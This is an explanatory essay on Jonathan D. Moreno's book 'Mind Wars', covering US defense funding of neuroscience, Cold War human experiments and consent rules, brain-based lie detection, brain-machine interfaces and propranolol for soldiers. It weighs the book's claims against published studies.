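# Jonathan D. Moreno's "Mind Wars" (2006) on brain research and national defense

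## The book, its author and the history behind it

*Mind Wars: Brain Research and National Defense* is a book by the American bioethicist Jonathan D. Moreno about US military and intelligence agencies' interest in brain science and the ethical questions it raises. Dana Press, the publishing arm of a foundation that supports brain research, published it in the fall of 2006, when Moreno directed the Center for Biomedical Ethics at the University of Virginia. A revised edition came out in 2012 with a new subtitle.

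Moreno's *Mind Wars* (2006) is a short book of 210 pages and eight chapters. The first chapter is "DARPA on Your Mind" and the last is "Toward an Ethics of Neurosecurity." DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds long-range research for the Pentagon, and "neurosecurity" is Moreno's word for the security questions that brain research raises and for their oversight. The chapters in between include one on reading the brain, one on improving soldiers and "Enter the Nonlethals," whose title refers to weapons meant to disable people without killing them. The Publishers Weekly reviewer noted that Moreno goes beyond the subtitle to cover soldiers' endurance and several kinds of disabling weapons, and that he leaves the main ethical discussion to the last chapter.

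*Mind Wars* began with a question about what security agencies' funding of neuroscience showed about their long-term aims. In an essay for the Center for American Progress, *The Role of Brain Research in National Defense*, Moreno recalls noticing that these agencies were paying for many of the most exciting experiments in the field, while press reports mentioned this only in passing. Scientists rarely asked about the agencies' aims, in Moreno's view, because each was working on a narrow problem, which an agency might see as one piece of a larger pattern.

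In the opening chapter of the 2012 edition, which Bellevue Literary Press has posted, Moreno explains that to win money for a project, a DARPA manager has to persuade the Pentagon that it meets some military need, however remote. A list of funded projects is therefore a rough list of what interests the military. It is much weaker evidence of what the military will ever have, since he estimates in the same chapter that about 90 percent of the agency's ideas fail.

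### Moreno's route to the subject

Moreno first encountered brain research as a child. When he was ten, two dozen people came to the 20-acre sanatorium run by his father, a psychiatrist, who was to observe the effects of LSD on them, according to Burke (2006) in *National Security, Neuroscience and Bioethics*, an interview for the New York Academy of Sciences. An early blog post, *Review: Mind Wars* (2006), describes this as a military test of the drug. The military connection is doubtful, because Burke doesn't mention it and neither does the extract Bellevue Literary Press reprints from a review in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, whose reviewer read the book partly as a son's attempt to understand his father's work.

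Moreno also came to the subject through government work, as a senior staff member of President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which investigated Cold War radiation research on people. According to a review of *Mind Wars* in the ProQuest database, that job prompted his earlier book, *Undue Risk: Secret State Experiments on Humans*, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Jonathan D. Moreno* page dates to 1999. The work made him alert to the ties between science, ethics and defense, and led strangers to telephone him about secret experiments.

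*Mind Wars* grew out of an essay that opens with one of those calls, *DARPA on Your Mind* (Moreno, 2004), written for the Dana Foundation's magazine *Cerebrum*. Moreno describes pulling over on the road to Washington to hear a woman say that she had read an earlier book of his and was the victim of a government experiment. He told her he could not help, and then the signal dropped. He goes on to discuss sleepless soldiers, improved memory, thought-controlled machines and brain scanning at a distance. He ends by asking for outside ethical advice to agencies like DARPA, a request that later became his proposal for a national advisory board. The book's first chapter has the same title as the essay, and in the 2012 edition it still opens with the phone call, in nearly the same words.

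### DARPA and dual use

The United States founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. In 2004 Moreno gave its budget as $3 billion for fiscal year 2005 and credited it with the Saturn rocket, the Stealth Fighter, the Predator, ground radar and the internet. The radar claim can only be true of later types, since armies were already using radar in the Second World War. He thought this record and the agency's willingness to wait decades for a result were reasons to take its stranger ambitions seriously.

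The book concentrates on DARPA, which is a small part of defense research. In a review for *Nature*, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Military applications of neuroscience* (2006), Charles Jennings put the Pentagon's research and development budget at $68 billion a year or more, which makes DARPA's share less than a twentieth. Jennings attributes the book's emphasis partly to DARPA being easier to see, because it supports unclassified work at universities. Moreno calls it "a science agency, not a spy agency." The focus is sensible, but it means the book is most informative about the most open of the agencies. In the 2012 edition, Moreno concedes that outsiders cannot know whether the CIA does its own brain research.

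*The Military and Dual Use Neuroscience* (2012), a blog article, quotes the first edition as finding that most of DARPA's "desired research proposals directly or indirectly involve the brain." This estimate needs care because, as the book's 2012 edition shows, Moreno had counted the topics in a single call for proposals, from early 2006, on military applications of biology. Only four of the sixteen topics refer outright to the brain or nerves: injuries that include neurotrauma, the decoding of neural signals, interfaces with the nervous system, and the neurobiology of behavior. Others concern subjects like biomolecular motors and the growth of materials, so the majority depends heavily on the word "indirectly." The estimate also counts topics, not dollars. When Burke suggested that most DARPA funding in 2006 had gone to brain-related work, Moreno corrected her, saying that much of it had,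 but not most. A later figure from Good Morning America, roughly $240 million for DARPA neuroscience in 2011, would come to about 8 percent of a $3 billion budget.

Much of this research is *dual use*, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, a defense agency paid for the network that grew into the internet, which civilians now use every day. Moreno's examples are closer to medicine. A device that lets an officer see whether a pilot is taking in too much information could also let a nurse check on a brain-injured patient at home.

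Moreno told Burke that the term has another sense, that the same tool can heal or harm. Healing and harm don't always correspond to civilian and military use, since an army doctor may use a drug to treat a traumatized soldier and a police force may use one to make a suspect talk. Moreno thinks the medical benefits make such technologies harder to discuss than nuclear or biological weapons. He also notes that agencies can adapt findings they didn't fund, so scientists can't keep a discovery out of military hands just by turning down military money.

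### The Cold War record

Moreno gives a historical explanation of why a defense department should pay for psychology. In *A Review of Mind Wars*, published in the *National Catholic Reporter* in 2007, Thieme traces the argument to the postwar change of the United States into a "garrison state," a country that regards the world as dangerous and feels safe only if it can project power everywhere. The key document is NSC-68, a secret 1950 policy paper. Thieme quotes its demand for "accelerated exploitation of the scientific potential" of the United States and its allies.

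The National Security Council's *NSC 68* supports this reading. Drafted by a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department, it called for a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength and more effort in intelligence and research, and it insisted that the cold war was "in fact a real war." According to Teaching American History's introduction to *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (1950), the request for the military services was under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and passed $60 billion in 1951. But the Korean War broke out in between, and the introduction credits the war with securing the paper's acceptance. NSC 68 provided the rationale for the build-up, but it is hard to say how much of the money would have come without Korea.

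Moreno calls the lasting result the "national security state," an arrangement in which perceived military need shapes government, budgets and research. Universities were part of it. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) discusses the historian Stuart Leslie's account of MIT, where military money built strong engineering programs and, in Leslie's judgment, also shaped engineering education around military requirements.

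Psychology also received military and intelligence money. *Review: Mind Wars* reports Moreno's estimates that the military and the CIA supplied nearly all federal funding for the behavioral sciences in the 1950s, and that more than a third of American research psychologists received some of it, often without knowing its source. These estimates are large and secondhand, but they are consistent with smaller facts, such as the almost $1 million the Air Force spent on a single Harvard project that used the new behavioral science to study Soviet society.

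During the Korean War, American officials suspected that captors had "brainwashed" US prisoners, possibly with hallucinogens, and the CIA and the Army began their own experiments. By Moreno's account, the CIA gave LSD to people without their knowledge in a program code-named MKULTRA. One was Frank Olson, an Army anthrax expert, who fell to his death from a New York hotel in 1953. Earlier that year, Harold Blauer (the essay spells the name "Blaur"), a tennis professional who had entered the New York State Psychiatric Institute with depression, died there of a mescaline overdose. He was an unwitting subject of research under a secret contract with the Army Chemical Corps. In the 1960s the Army gave LSD to thousands of soldiers, many of whom seem to have known that they would receive a hallucinogen but not where or how. The record is incomplete because the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered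 the MKULTRA files destroyed in 1973. Thieme notes that investigators could reconstruct the program only from financial papers the agency had overlooked.

### Consent on paper

All this happened after the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, where in 1947 the judges set out a code of ten principles for experiments on human beings. The code begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." *Fifty Years Later* (1997), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, concludes that the code had more than one author. Moreno writes that less than two months after Blauer's death, the Secretary of Defense issued a top-secret memorandum making the code Pentagon policy for atomic, biological and chemical warfare experiments.

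The memorandum survives and confirms Moreno's account. In *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research*, dated February 26, 1953, Secretary of Defense Charles E. Wilson repeated the Nuremberg sentence word for word. He went further than the judges by requiring subjects to consent in writing, before a witness. Researchers first had to explain the nature, duration, purpose and hazards of the experiment. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment in writing. Wilson also kept in force a ban on experiments with prisoners of war.

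*Review: Mind Wars* credits the book with showing that informed consent began in the military decades before universities took it up. Wilson's written rules give this claim some support, but they covered only research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, and he addressed them to the three armed services, not to the CIA. They were also secret for some twenty years, so a research subject could hardly have appealed to them during that time. *Wilson Memorandum*, an encyclopedia entry, dates their release to 1973, though the stamp on the document itself reads August 22, 1975.

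The services did not apply them consistently either. The National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993) reports that the Army's version required the Secretary's approval without describing which experiments needed it, a "loophole" that allowed "selective compliance." In August 1953 the Army submitted seven projects. It did not submit Operation TOP HAT, in which Chemical Corps personnel took part in decontamination tests at Fort McClellan, Alabama, because the operation was labeled a local field exercise. The LSD tests of the 1960s look like another failure if they counted as chemical warfare research, because soldiers who did not know where or how they would get the drug had been told less than Wilson required.

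The problem also arose in other decades. *Military Personnel as Research Subjects*, another encyclopedia article, describes how "lies and half-truths" drew nearly 60,000 service members into secret tests of mustard agents and lewisite, a blistering arsenic compound. During the 1991 Gulf War, the military sought a waiver of its own consent rules so it could give troops investigational drugs and vaccines.

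### What Moreno had to go on

Moreno relied on public documents and interviews for his account of present-day programs. DARPA publishes strategic plans and calls for proposals, its directors testify to Congress, and its university grantees publish papers. Some scientists and former agency employees talked to him, but others "clammed up," in a phrase that Thieme quotes. Many government contacts spoke only on condition of anonymity, and Thieme objects that this leaves readers unable to check what they said.

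Moreno took the neuroscientists' reluctance as confirmation that the matter was important. That inference seems weak, because he himself offers the more ordinary explanations that scientists worry about future grants and dread any association with "mind reading" or "mind control."

Moreno has the same worry about being associated with conspiracy theories. He estimates that there are thousands of people like the woman on the telephone, and he has heard from many of them in his work for presidential commissions, often in lucid accounts of things he finds fantastic. He considers them misguided but sees an "irreducible kernel of truth" in what they believe, since scientists with security-agency support have taken a great interest in controlling minds. He accepts that documented institutional history but rejects the further claim that an agency is now working on a particular person's brain. Early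 in the book he assures readers that he is "no loose cannon" and lists his academic credentials, and he told Burke that he wanted to dissociate himself from the conspiracy theories. He added that a medical researcher in Karachi had told him the same belief was common among patients in Pakistan.

Thieme doubts that the line is so easy to draw, and asks whether Moreno would also have thought MKULTRA's victims deluded if they had come to him before the documents surfaced. Quite possibly he would have, because secrecy makes a true report and a delusion sound alike. But that is no reason to believe any particular caller, and Moreno's case depends on experiments that the government has since acknowledged and programs that DARPA announces in public, not on what callers told him.

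## Reading brains and connecting them to machines

Moreno's callers feared that someone could read their minds. In his Center for American Progress essay, he says he doesn't know whether any current project counts as "mind reading," though some "seem pretty close." The phrase covers three abilities. Researchers can correlate brain activity with a task or experience, for example by finding which areas respond when a volunteer looks at a face. They can try to detect whether a particular person is lying or recognizes something. They can also try to recover what a person is thinking without a list of possible answers.

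By 2006 researchers had a great deal of evidence that brain activity correlates with mental states, and some laboratory evidence that they could detect lies and recognition in cooperative volunteers. They had almost no evidence that they could recover free thoughts. Moreno mentions a claim by some neuroscientists that fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, could show when someone was thinking of a certain number. Even if it could, scientists know what sort of thought to look for when a volunteer has agreed to think of a number, but not when the subject is an enemy soldier.

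### Lie detection with fMRI

The polygraph measures blood pressure, heart rate and breathing, which are signs of stress, so a nervous person can fail it while telling the truth and a calm liar can pass. Researchers who use fMRI for lie detection try to measure the thinking that goes into a lie. As the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience explains, active nerve cells need oxygen, and the scanner measures small changes in the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood. Researchers compare these changes when a person is lying and when they are telling the truth. They expect a difference because a liar has to hold back the true answer and produce another one.

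*Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI* (Langleben, Loughead and colleagues, 2005) reports a partly DARPA-funded test of the method on 26 male undergraduates. Each student received an envelope containing the five of clubs, the seven of spades and $20. The lead researcher told him to deny having one card and admit to having the other, and said he could keep the money only if he hid the first card successfully, though the payment didn't actually depend on this. For about 14 minutes in the scanner, the student pressed "yes" or "no" as cards appeared, including the two from the envelope, which came up 24 times each.

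The researchers measured the change in signal in 19 brain regions for each answer, and used data from 22 of the students to fit a statistical model that estimated whether the answer was a lie. The model classified 78 percent of individual answers correctly, compared with about half for guessing. It correctly identified 76 percent of the lies and 80 percent of the true answers. For the four remaining students, whose data were not used to fit the model, overall accuracy was 76.5 percent, but the model identified only 69 percent of the lies. Langleben and colleagues suggested that the method might work better for confirming a suspicion than for screening.

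At the study's normal statistical threshold, no brain region was significantly more active during lies than during true answers, and several were more active during true answers. This complicates the idea that lying takes extra effort. Half of the 22 students said they had deliberately concentrated on the card they were supposed to admit to, so the model may have been detecting attention as well as deception. A suspect can also choose where to direct attention, and Langleben and colleagues note that people had already used this trick to beat a similar test based on brain waves.

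*Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (2005) reports a higher figure, 88 percent, for people whose data had not been used to train the program. But its 22 participants were also performing a set task, and a person who lies because a scientist asked him to isn't really deceiving anyone. The psychologist Joshua Greene studied something closer to real dishonesty, identifying cheats by their improbably high scores. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *fMRI proves honest people don’t even think about lying*, brain regions involved in self-control were active in these people both when they lied and when they chose not to. A scanner might therefore identify a dishonest person but not which of that person's answers were lies.

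The most authoritative assessment from the period is the National Research Council's *Emerging Cognitive Neuroscience and Related Technologies* (2008), written for the Defense Intelligence Agency by a committee in which Moreno took part. All the members agreed that there was too little high-quality research to support using any single brain or body measurement, including fMRI, to detect deception. They disagreed about near-term prospects, with those who did brain imaging mostly finding the published studies promising. The committee recommended more research that combined several kinds of measurement.

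Companies sold fMRI lie detection without waiting for this research. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (Tennison and Moreno, 2012) names two of them, No Lie MRI and Cephos, and reports that No Lie MRI marketed its tests to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Langleben was more cautious. In an article on courtroom use, Langleben and Moriarty (2012) called it "a risky leap from existing data" for an expert to testify, before any clinical trials, that a witness had answered a particular question deceptively.

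Later assessments are similar. Farah (2014) wrote that nobody had yet shown any method of lie detection to be highly accurate. Some studies claimed accuracy of 90 percent or more, but *Integrating Brain Science and Law* pointed out in 2017 that their subjects were willing and fairly relaxed. The hoped-for replacement for the polygraph had still not arrived by 2024, when a review, *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, discussed fMRI as something interrogators "could" use in special cases.

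### Brain fingerprinting

"Brain fingerprinting" tests whether a person recognizes something, and the person does not have to lie or even speak. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. When people see something that they recognize and that means something to them, the recording shows a positive wave, called the P300, roughly 300 milliseconds later. Dissident Voice's *Neuroscience, National Security & the “War on Terror”* (2008), a hostile account of the programs in Moreno's book, incorrectly describes the test as a use of fMRI.

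An examiner shows the suspect a series of pictures or words. Most are irrelevant, but a few refer to details that only someone involved in the crime should know. Because a single response is hard to distinguish from the brain's other electrical activity, the examiner repeats the items and averages the recordings. If the crime details produce a clearly larger wave than the irrelevant items, the examiner infers that the suspect recognized them.

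A reporter describes taking such a test in the ABA Journal article *True Lies*. He first circled any cities, months or weapons on a list that already had special meaning for him, because a man born in July may produce a P300 at the word "July" whether or not he is a terrorist. He was then told that his "commander" planned to bomb Houston in July, and he had to choose a target in the city and recommend it by email. In a mock-terrorism study of this kind by Meixner and Rosenfeld (2011), in which the examiner knew the details of the plot, the test flagged all 12 "guilty" participants and none of the innocent ones.

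That is a good result for a small study, but it depends on the innocent participants knowing nothing about the plot. Outside the laboratory, a witness would recognize a crime scene, and so might someone who had seen it on the news. A recognition test does avoid one problem with lie detection. Reason's *A Truth Machine* (2001) points out that a mistaken eyewitness isn't lying, because he believes what he is saying.

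Investigators were already using brain fingerprinting when Moreno wrote his book. IEEE Spectrum (2005) reported that a Seattle company, Brain Fingerprinting Laboratories, was promoting it aggressively and that India had used it in prominent terrorism cases. It was also used in a failed attempt to stop the execution of Jimmie Rae Slaughter in Oklahoma. In a comment beneath the Dissident Voice article, its author, Tom Burghardt, writes that *Mind Wars* puts the FBI's and CIA's investment in such tests at about $1 million and objects that outsiders can't evaluate them because the methods are proprietary. The objection is strong because such a test might decide whether someone is executed.

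### Scanning an airport crowd

In his 2004 essay, Moreno imagined scanning people's brains without their cooperation. He noted that surgeons could already operate on patients inside certain MRI systems. If engineers could extend the technique to detect blood flow from farther away, authorities could install scanners in airports and stop anyone with increased flow in circuits associated with aggression. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Mind Wars*, the book reports that military contractors had been researching ways to scan enemy soldiers' brains from a distance.

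The surgical comparison doesn't help much, because those patients are still inside the magnet's field. Langleben's scanner needed a 3-tesla field around the head of a student who was trying to keep still. A field that strong across a terminal would pull on every suitcase containing steel.

Light is a more plausible basis for remote scanning than magnetism. Philadelphia Magazine's *The End of the Lie* (2005) describes the "Cognosensor" of Britton Chance, a scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Chance had tested it at the Department of Defense and called the results accurate. He said work on a remote version was under way, and the article presents a scenario in which a guard points a penlight at travelers' foreheads from across the terminal. Three years later, remote scanning was still a hope. The National Research Council listed the screening of terrorism suspects at checkpoints among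 possible uses, but warned that such predictions are "always speculative." Fiano's *Brain Imaging Technologies May Offer Intelligence, Defense Applications* (2008) quotes an expert who could say only that "it is hoped" imaging would become remote and faster.

Even a working device could flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose that a remote scanner detected hostile intent as accurately as Langleben's model detected lies about playing cards, and that ten of a million passengers were attackers. It would flag seven or eight of the attackers, along with about 204,500 innocent people. The signal is also doubtful, because a traveler who has just missed a connection may be angrier than a calm, well-trained attacker.

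Moreno foresaw part of this. He wrote that a real security benefit "might be beside the point" for officials who wanted to look as though they were doing all they could. This is the most convincing part of his scenario, since it requires only that an agency buy a scanner, whether or not it works. Tennison and Moreno later wrote more generally that the military looks for promising technologies to deploy, and so may use one before scientists have validated it.

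### From electrode to robot arm

A brain-machine interface turns neural signals into commands for a device, or sends signals from a device into the brain. Moreno's main example was a monkey that moved a robot arm using only its neural activity. *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates* (2003), from Duke University, by Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues, gives the fullest account of such an experiment. DARPA was among the funders.

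Surgeons implanted fine wires in the brains of two macaques, 96 in one and 320 in the other. The wires picked up the firing of individual neurons and small clusters of neurons in several areas of the frontal and parietal cortex involved in planning, making and sensing movement. Each monkey used a hand-held pole to move a cursor onto a target on a screen, and squeezed the pole to "grasp" a virtual object, earning juice when it succeeded. Meanwhile, a computer recorded the neurons' firing and the hand's movements.

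The computer needed these recordings to build a decoder, a formula that predicts movement from neural firing. The Duke decoder was a linear regression:

y(t) = b + Σ a(u) · x(t − u) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the quantity to predict at time t, such as the hand's velocity or grip force, and x(t − u) is the set of firing rates a short time u earlier. The weights a(u) determine how much each neuron's activity counts at each delay, b is a constant and ε(t) is the remaining error. The researchers based each prediction on the previous second of brain activity, counting firing in ten steps of a tenth of a second each.

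Once the predictions were good, the researchers fixed the weights and let the decoder, instead of the pole, move the cursor. The monkeys kept moving their arms at first, then found that they didn't need to and stopped for periods, during which their arm muscles showed almost no activity. The team also added a robot arm with a gripper, which responded to the decoder after 60 to 90 milliseconds. Because the robot was slower than the cursor alone, performance dropped and took about seven sessions to recover.

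In well-trained monkeys, the decoder accounted for up to 85 percent of the variation in hand position, 80 percent in velocity and 95 percent in gripping force. It typically needed signals from more than 30 neurons to make acceptable predictions, and its accuracy improved with more neurons. The monkeys eventually did about as well using brain signals as they had using the pole.

Moreno reports that in 2002 DARPA told Congress that signals like these were the monkey's "very thoughts" about moving its arm. The Duke results support this in a narrow sense, since the signals still worked when the arm was at rest. But the method would not reveal thoughts the monkey wanted to hide. The decoder could interpret only the kinds of movement the researchers had trained it on, and the monkey had every reason to cooperate.

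Moreno expected that paralyzed people would control limbs through implants, and researchers have gone some way toward this. By 2011, a person with tetraplegia had controlled a computer cursor 1,000 days after receiving a brain implant called BrainGate. *Noninvasive Electroencephalogram Based Control of a Robotic Arm* (2016) described an experiment in which 13 healthy people picked up objects with a robot arm using only scalp electrodes. The researchers made the task easier by splitting it into two steps, steering the arm over an object and then lowering it. Basic research on monkeys continues too. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* is a 2025 study of how the brain's plans change as it learns to use a brain interface. In it, two rhesus monkeys used such an interface to move a cursor through three-dimensional virtual reality.

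Moreno also expected a military use. He argued that once a computer has digitized the impulses, it can encrypt them and send them over the internet to maneuver an aircraft or release a weapon. The principle is sound, and Tennison and Moreno cite a 2007 experiment in which a monkey's brain activity controlled a walking robot on the other side of the world. The benefit to a healthy pilot is less clear, since the Duke monkeys needed brain surgery and weeks of practice to do roughly what they could already do by hand.

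### Roborats and the cognitive cockpit

Interfaces can also send signals into a brain. In a short 2002 paper in *Nature*, Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues described guiding rats by remote control. They cued a rat to turn left or right by stimulating the brain area that handles touch from the whiskers, and rewarded correct turns by stimulating a pleasure pathway. This is ordinary animal training with the cue and reward delivered by electrode, and is far from taking over the animal's will.

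Dissident Voice lists these "roborats" among the projects in *Mind Wars*, along with "robodogs." It says one purpose was clearing mines but gives no evidence that either animal ever did so.

DARPA's Augmented Cognition program, which *Mind Wars* also covers, had the more modest aim of measuring how busy a person's brain was and adjusting the equipment to match. In the "cognitive cockpit," a computer would monitor a pilot's brain activity and select what information to present and how. If the pilot's eyes were overloaded, it might give a warning by sound, and it could delay less urgent information.

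This is the military application that best fits the science of 2006, because it needs only a correlation between brain activity and workload. The pilot also wants it to work, unlike a suspect in an interrogation. Tennison and Moreno reported that by 2012 DARPA seemed to have dropped the program's title and funding arrangement, while the idea continued in projects such as binoculars meant to alert soldiers to dangers that their brains had registered but they had not consciously noticed.

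### Private thoughts and distant weapons

People often guess at each other's thoughts from faces and posture, but Moreno thinks brain scanning makes them nervous because it could give a distant authority access to what they consider private. The Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics, an advocacy group, wanted the law to recognize a fundamental right to control one's own mind. In June 2006, according to *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, the American Civil Liberties Union held a forum on the technology and filed a request for government records about it. Much of the concern was about the interrogation of terrorism suspects.

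The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself." Courts let the police take fingerprints and blood from an unwilling suspect because these are physical evidence, not testimony. A brain recording is hard to classify. A P300 is as involuntary as a blood type, and the suspect says nothing, so it resembles physical evidence. But investigators want it only because it reveals what the suspect remembers, which they would otherwise have to ask. Tennison and Moreno report the argument that compulsory scans would violate the amendment because the evidence is so closely tied to the defendant's mind. This seems right for recognition tests, where the P300 serves as an answer to a question.

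The Fifth Amendment's wording refers to criminal cases, so it offers less protection to an airline passenger or a detainee whom nobody plans to put on trial. For the passenger, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches is more relevant. A remote scan would be an unusual search, since the traveler might never know it had happened. Moreno also worried about methods moving from war to policing. When he spoke to Burke about a chemical that might make detainees trusting, he asked whether domestic authorities would get to use it too.

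There are also arguments for these tests. Moreno mentions the hope that better lie detection could replace torture. *Scanning People's Intentions* (Schneier, 2007) quotes the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes, who feared that scanning for criminal intentions might become compulsory but added that a ban would deny innocent people "the possibility of proving their innocence." Slaughter's lawyers wanted the technology for much the same reason. Both arguments depend on accuracy that nobody had demonstrated. An interrogator who trusts a faulty test may become harsher with a truthful prisoner. And if innocent people can volunteer for a scan, others may start to see refusal as a sign of guilt.

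A different worry about brain-controlled weapons is that they could distance attackers from the violence they cause. Tennison and Moreno place them in a long history of weapons, from firearms to bombers to drones, that each made combat less immediate for the attacker. In 2004 Moreno doubted that any tactical advantage could be great enough to be unfair, and he expected defenders of the research to argue that more precise weapons would spare civilians.

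Controlling a drone through a neural interface could make responsibility harder to assign, though it would add little to the pilot's distance from the target, since pilots using joysticks are already thousands of miles away. Pressing a button is a clear action, whereas a decoder infers a command from neural activity and sometimes gets it wrong. If a weapon went off by mistake, investigators would have to work out whether the pilot had intended to fire, had only thought about firing, or had done neither.

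## Changing what soldiers and enemies can do and feel

Soldiers who control machines by thought still get tired, frightened and forgetful, and the book's chapter "Building better soldiers" is about changing that. In a passage quoted on an online forum (lou_lou, 2008), Moreno calls the human being "the oldest instrument of warfare and also its weakest link." He predicts that the first to build better soldiers by medical means will have made a huge advance in the arms race.

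### Treatment, enhancement and propranolol

Tennison and Moreno define treatment as returning a sick person to normal health, and enhancement as raising a healthy person's abilities above the norm. This distinction can be hard to apply to propranolol, a beta-blocker that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and irregular heartbeats. It blocks receptors through which adrenaline acts, and people also take it for stage fright and exam nerves (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Therapeutic potential of propranolol in central nervous system disorders*). A heart patient on propranolol is receiving treatment, while a violinist who takes it to steady her hands is probably enhancing her performance, unless stage fright counts as an illness.

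A soldier might take the same pill before a battle to avoid post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a terrible event keep intruding. This use is closer to vaccination than to treatment or enhancement, because the soldier is healthy and isn't trying to be better than normal. *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* (Brown, 2024) reports that the classification was still under discussion in 2023, when a conference considered whether the idea of a "super soldier" requires a distinction between medical and nonmedical interventions.

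Adrenaline strengthens memories of emotional events, and a terrifying event may release so much of it that the memory becomes too strong. Propranolol blocks adrenaline's effects in the brain, so taking it soon after the event might prevent PTSD. Pitman, Sanders and colleagues tested this theory on 41 emergency department patients, about 70 percent of whom had been in motor vehicle accidents, in *Pilot Study of Secondary Prevention of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder with Propranolol* (2002). They randomly assigned 18 patients to propranolol and 23 to a placebo. Patients took the first 40-milligram dose within six hours of the event, continued with four doses a day for ten days, and then tapered off.

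A month after the event, a psychologist interviewed the patients who returned and scored the severity of their symptoms. The 11 propranolol patients averaged 27.6 and the 20 placebo patients 35.5. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). By three months the averages were nearly equal, at 21.1 and 20.5.

The researchers then played each patient a recording that described the event in the patient's own words, and asked the patient to imagine it for 30 seconds. They measured heart rate, sweating and tension in the facial muscles, and used a formula based on data from earlier volunteers to decide who was reacting like a person with PTSD. None of the eight propranolol patients did, compared with six of the 14 placebo patients. The reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the direction the researchers hoped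 for. A two-tailed test on the same numbers gives about 0.051, just over the usual cutoff. Almost half of the original patients had dropped out before this session.

In his Center for American Progress essay, Moreno gives the placebo figure as 40 percent. He acknowledges that the difference in symptoms at one month was not significant, but considers the physiological result "more important." He leaves out the three-month symptom scores, which presumably matter more to patients than their physical reactions. Those reactions are evidently a poor substitute for asking patients about their symptoms, since one treated patient still had PTSD at three months even though the formula gave that patient only a 4 percent chance of having it.

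In a second small study soon afterward, one of the 11 people who took propranolol had PTSD two months later, compared with three of the eight who took nothing, according to a 2025 systematic review and meta-analysis by Li, Zhang and colleagues. A researcher said in UCSF's 2003 announcement that the results could have profound consequences if they held up after "five or ten replications." But *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* reported in 2016 that two later controlled studies, one by the group that ran the 2002 trial, had failed to show that the drug prevented PTSD. In 2022, Cochrane's *Medicines for preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* combined three trials with 88 participants and estimated that the risk of PTSD with propranolol was 0.77 times the risk with a placebo. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.92, so the drug might have cut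 the risk by about two-thirds or nearly doubled it.

Other researchers have given propranolol to people who already have PTSD. The patient takes the drug and later reads aloud an account of the trauma. In theory, the brain has to store a recalled memory again, and the drug weakens the memory as this happens. *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* (2018) describes a trial of six weekly sessions with 60 adults. *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD* reports that propranolol did better than a placebo in that trial but not in a similar one with 66 patients in 2021.

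Li and colleagues pooled seven trials of propranolol with 251 participants and found a benefit. But they combined prevention trials with treatment trials, and wrongly reported that neither group in the 2002 trial had abnormal physiological responses. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the evidence was still too weak to justify routinely using the drug against traumatic memories.

### The argument about guilt

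In all these trials, people took propranolol after the trauma. Moreno worried more about giving it beforehand, and asked Burke, "do we want an army of guilt-free soldiers?"

Moreno leaves this as a question, but it has an argument behind it. Propranolol weakens the connection between a memory and its emotions. That connection helps restrain soldiers, because someone who feels terrible about shooting a civilian will be more careful next time. So a drug that protects soldiers from trauma may also take away part of their conscience.

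Some laboratory evidence supports the claim about memory. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* reports that healthy people who took propranolol before hearing a distressing story later recalled less of the stressful material, while their general recall was normal. But hearing a story is very different from being in combat, and the 2002 trial measured heart rate and sweating, not guilt. Guilt also includes the belief that one has done something wrong. A soldier on propranolol would still remember the shooting and could still believe it was wrong.

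Propranolol also has practical drawbacks. Soldiers rarely know which day will be traumatic, so they might have to take the drug for months, and it can cause drowsiness and dizziness. Burbiel (2015), in *Primary prevention of posttraumatic stress disorder*, reviewed propranolol and other drugs that people might take before a trauma and concluded that none was well suited to regular use.

The claim about restraint is plausible but incomplete. Remorse can't explain why a soldier who has never killed a civilian refrains from doing so. Training, orders, fear of punishment and sympathy for the civilian may all play a part. Propranolol might affect some of these directly, since *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs* lists reduced emotional arousal among the drug's effects. That could make a soldier more callous, but also less likely to panic and shoot the wrong person.

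The conclusion that preventing trauma would weaken conscience also assumes that trauma and guilt go together, which they often don't. A medic can develop PTSD after doing nothing wrong, as can someone whose car was hit by a truck. PTSD can also cause emotional numbness, so preventing it might preserve some of the feelings that Moreno wants to protect. His argument is a good reason to study a pill's effects on moral judgment before giving it to every soldier going into battle, but a much weaker reason to withhold an effective treatment from someone already suffering.

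### Staying awake

Armies have more experience with drugs that keep soldiers awake. Moreno goes back to 1883, when Bavarian soldiers were given cocaine on maneuvers to test whether it helped with fatigue. American pilots have used amphetamines, known as "go pills." Tennison and Moreno write that these came to public attention in 2003, after two pilots who had been taking the amphetamine Dexedrine accidentally killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight others in Afghanistan. The drug may not have caused the mistake, because fatigue can also impair judgment.

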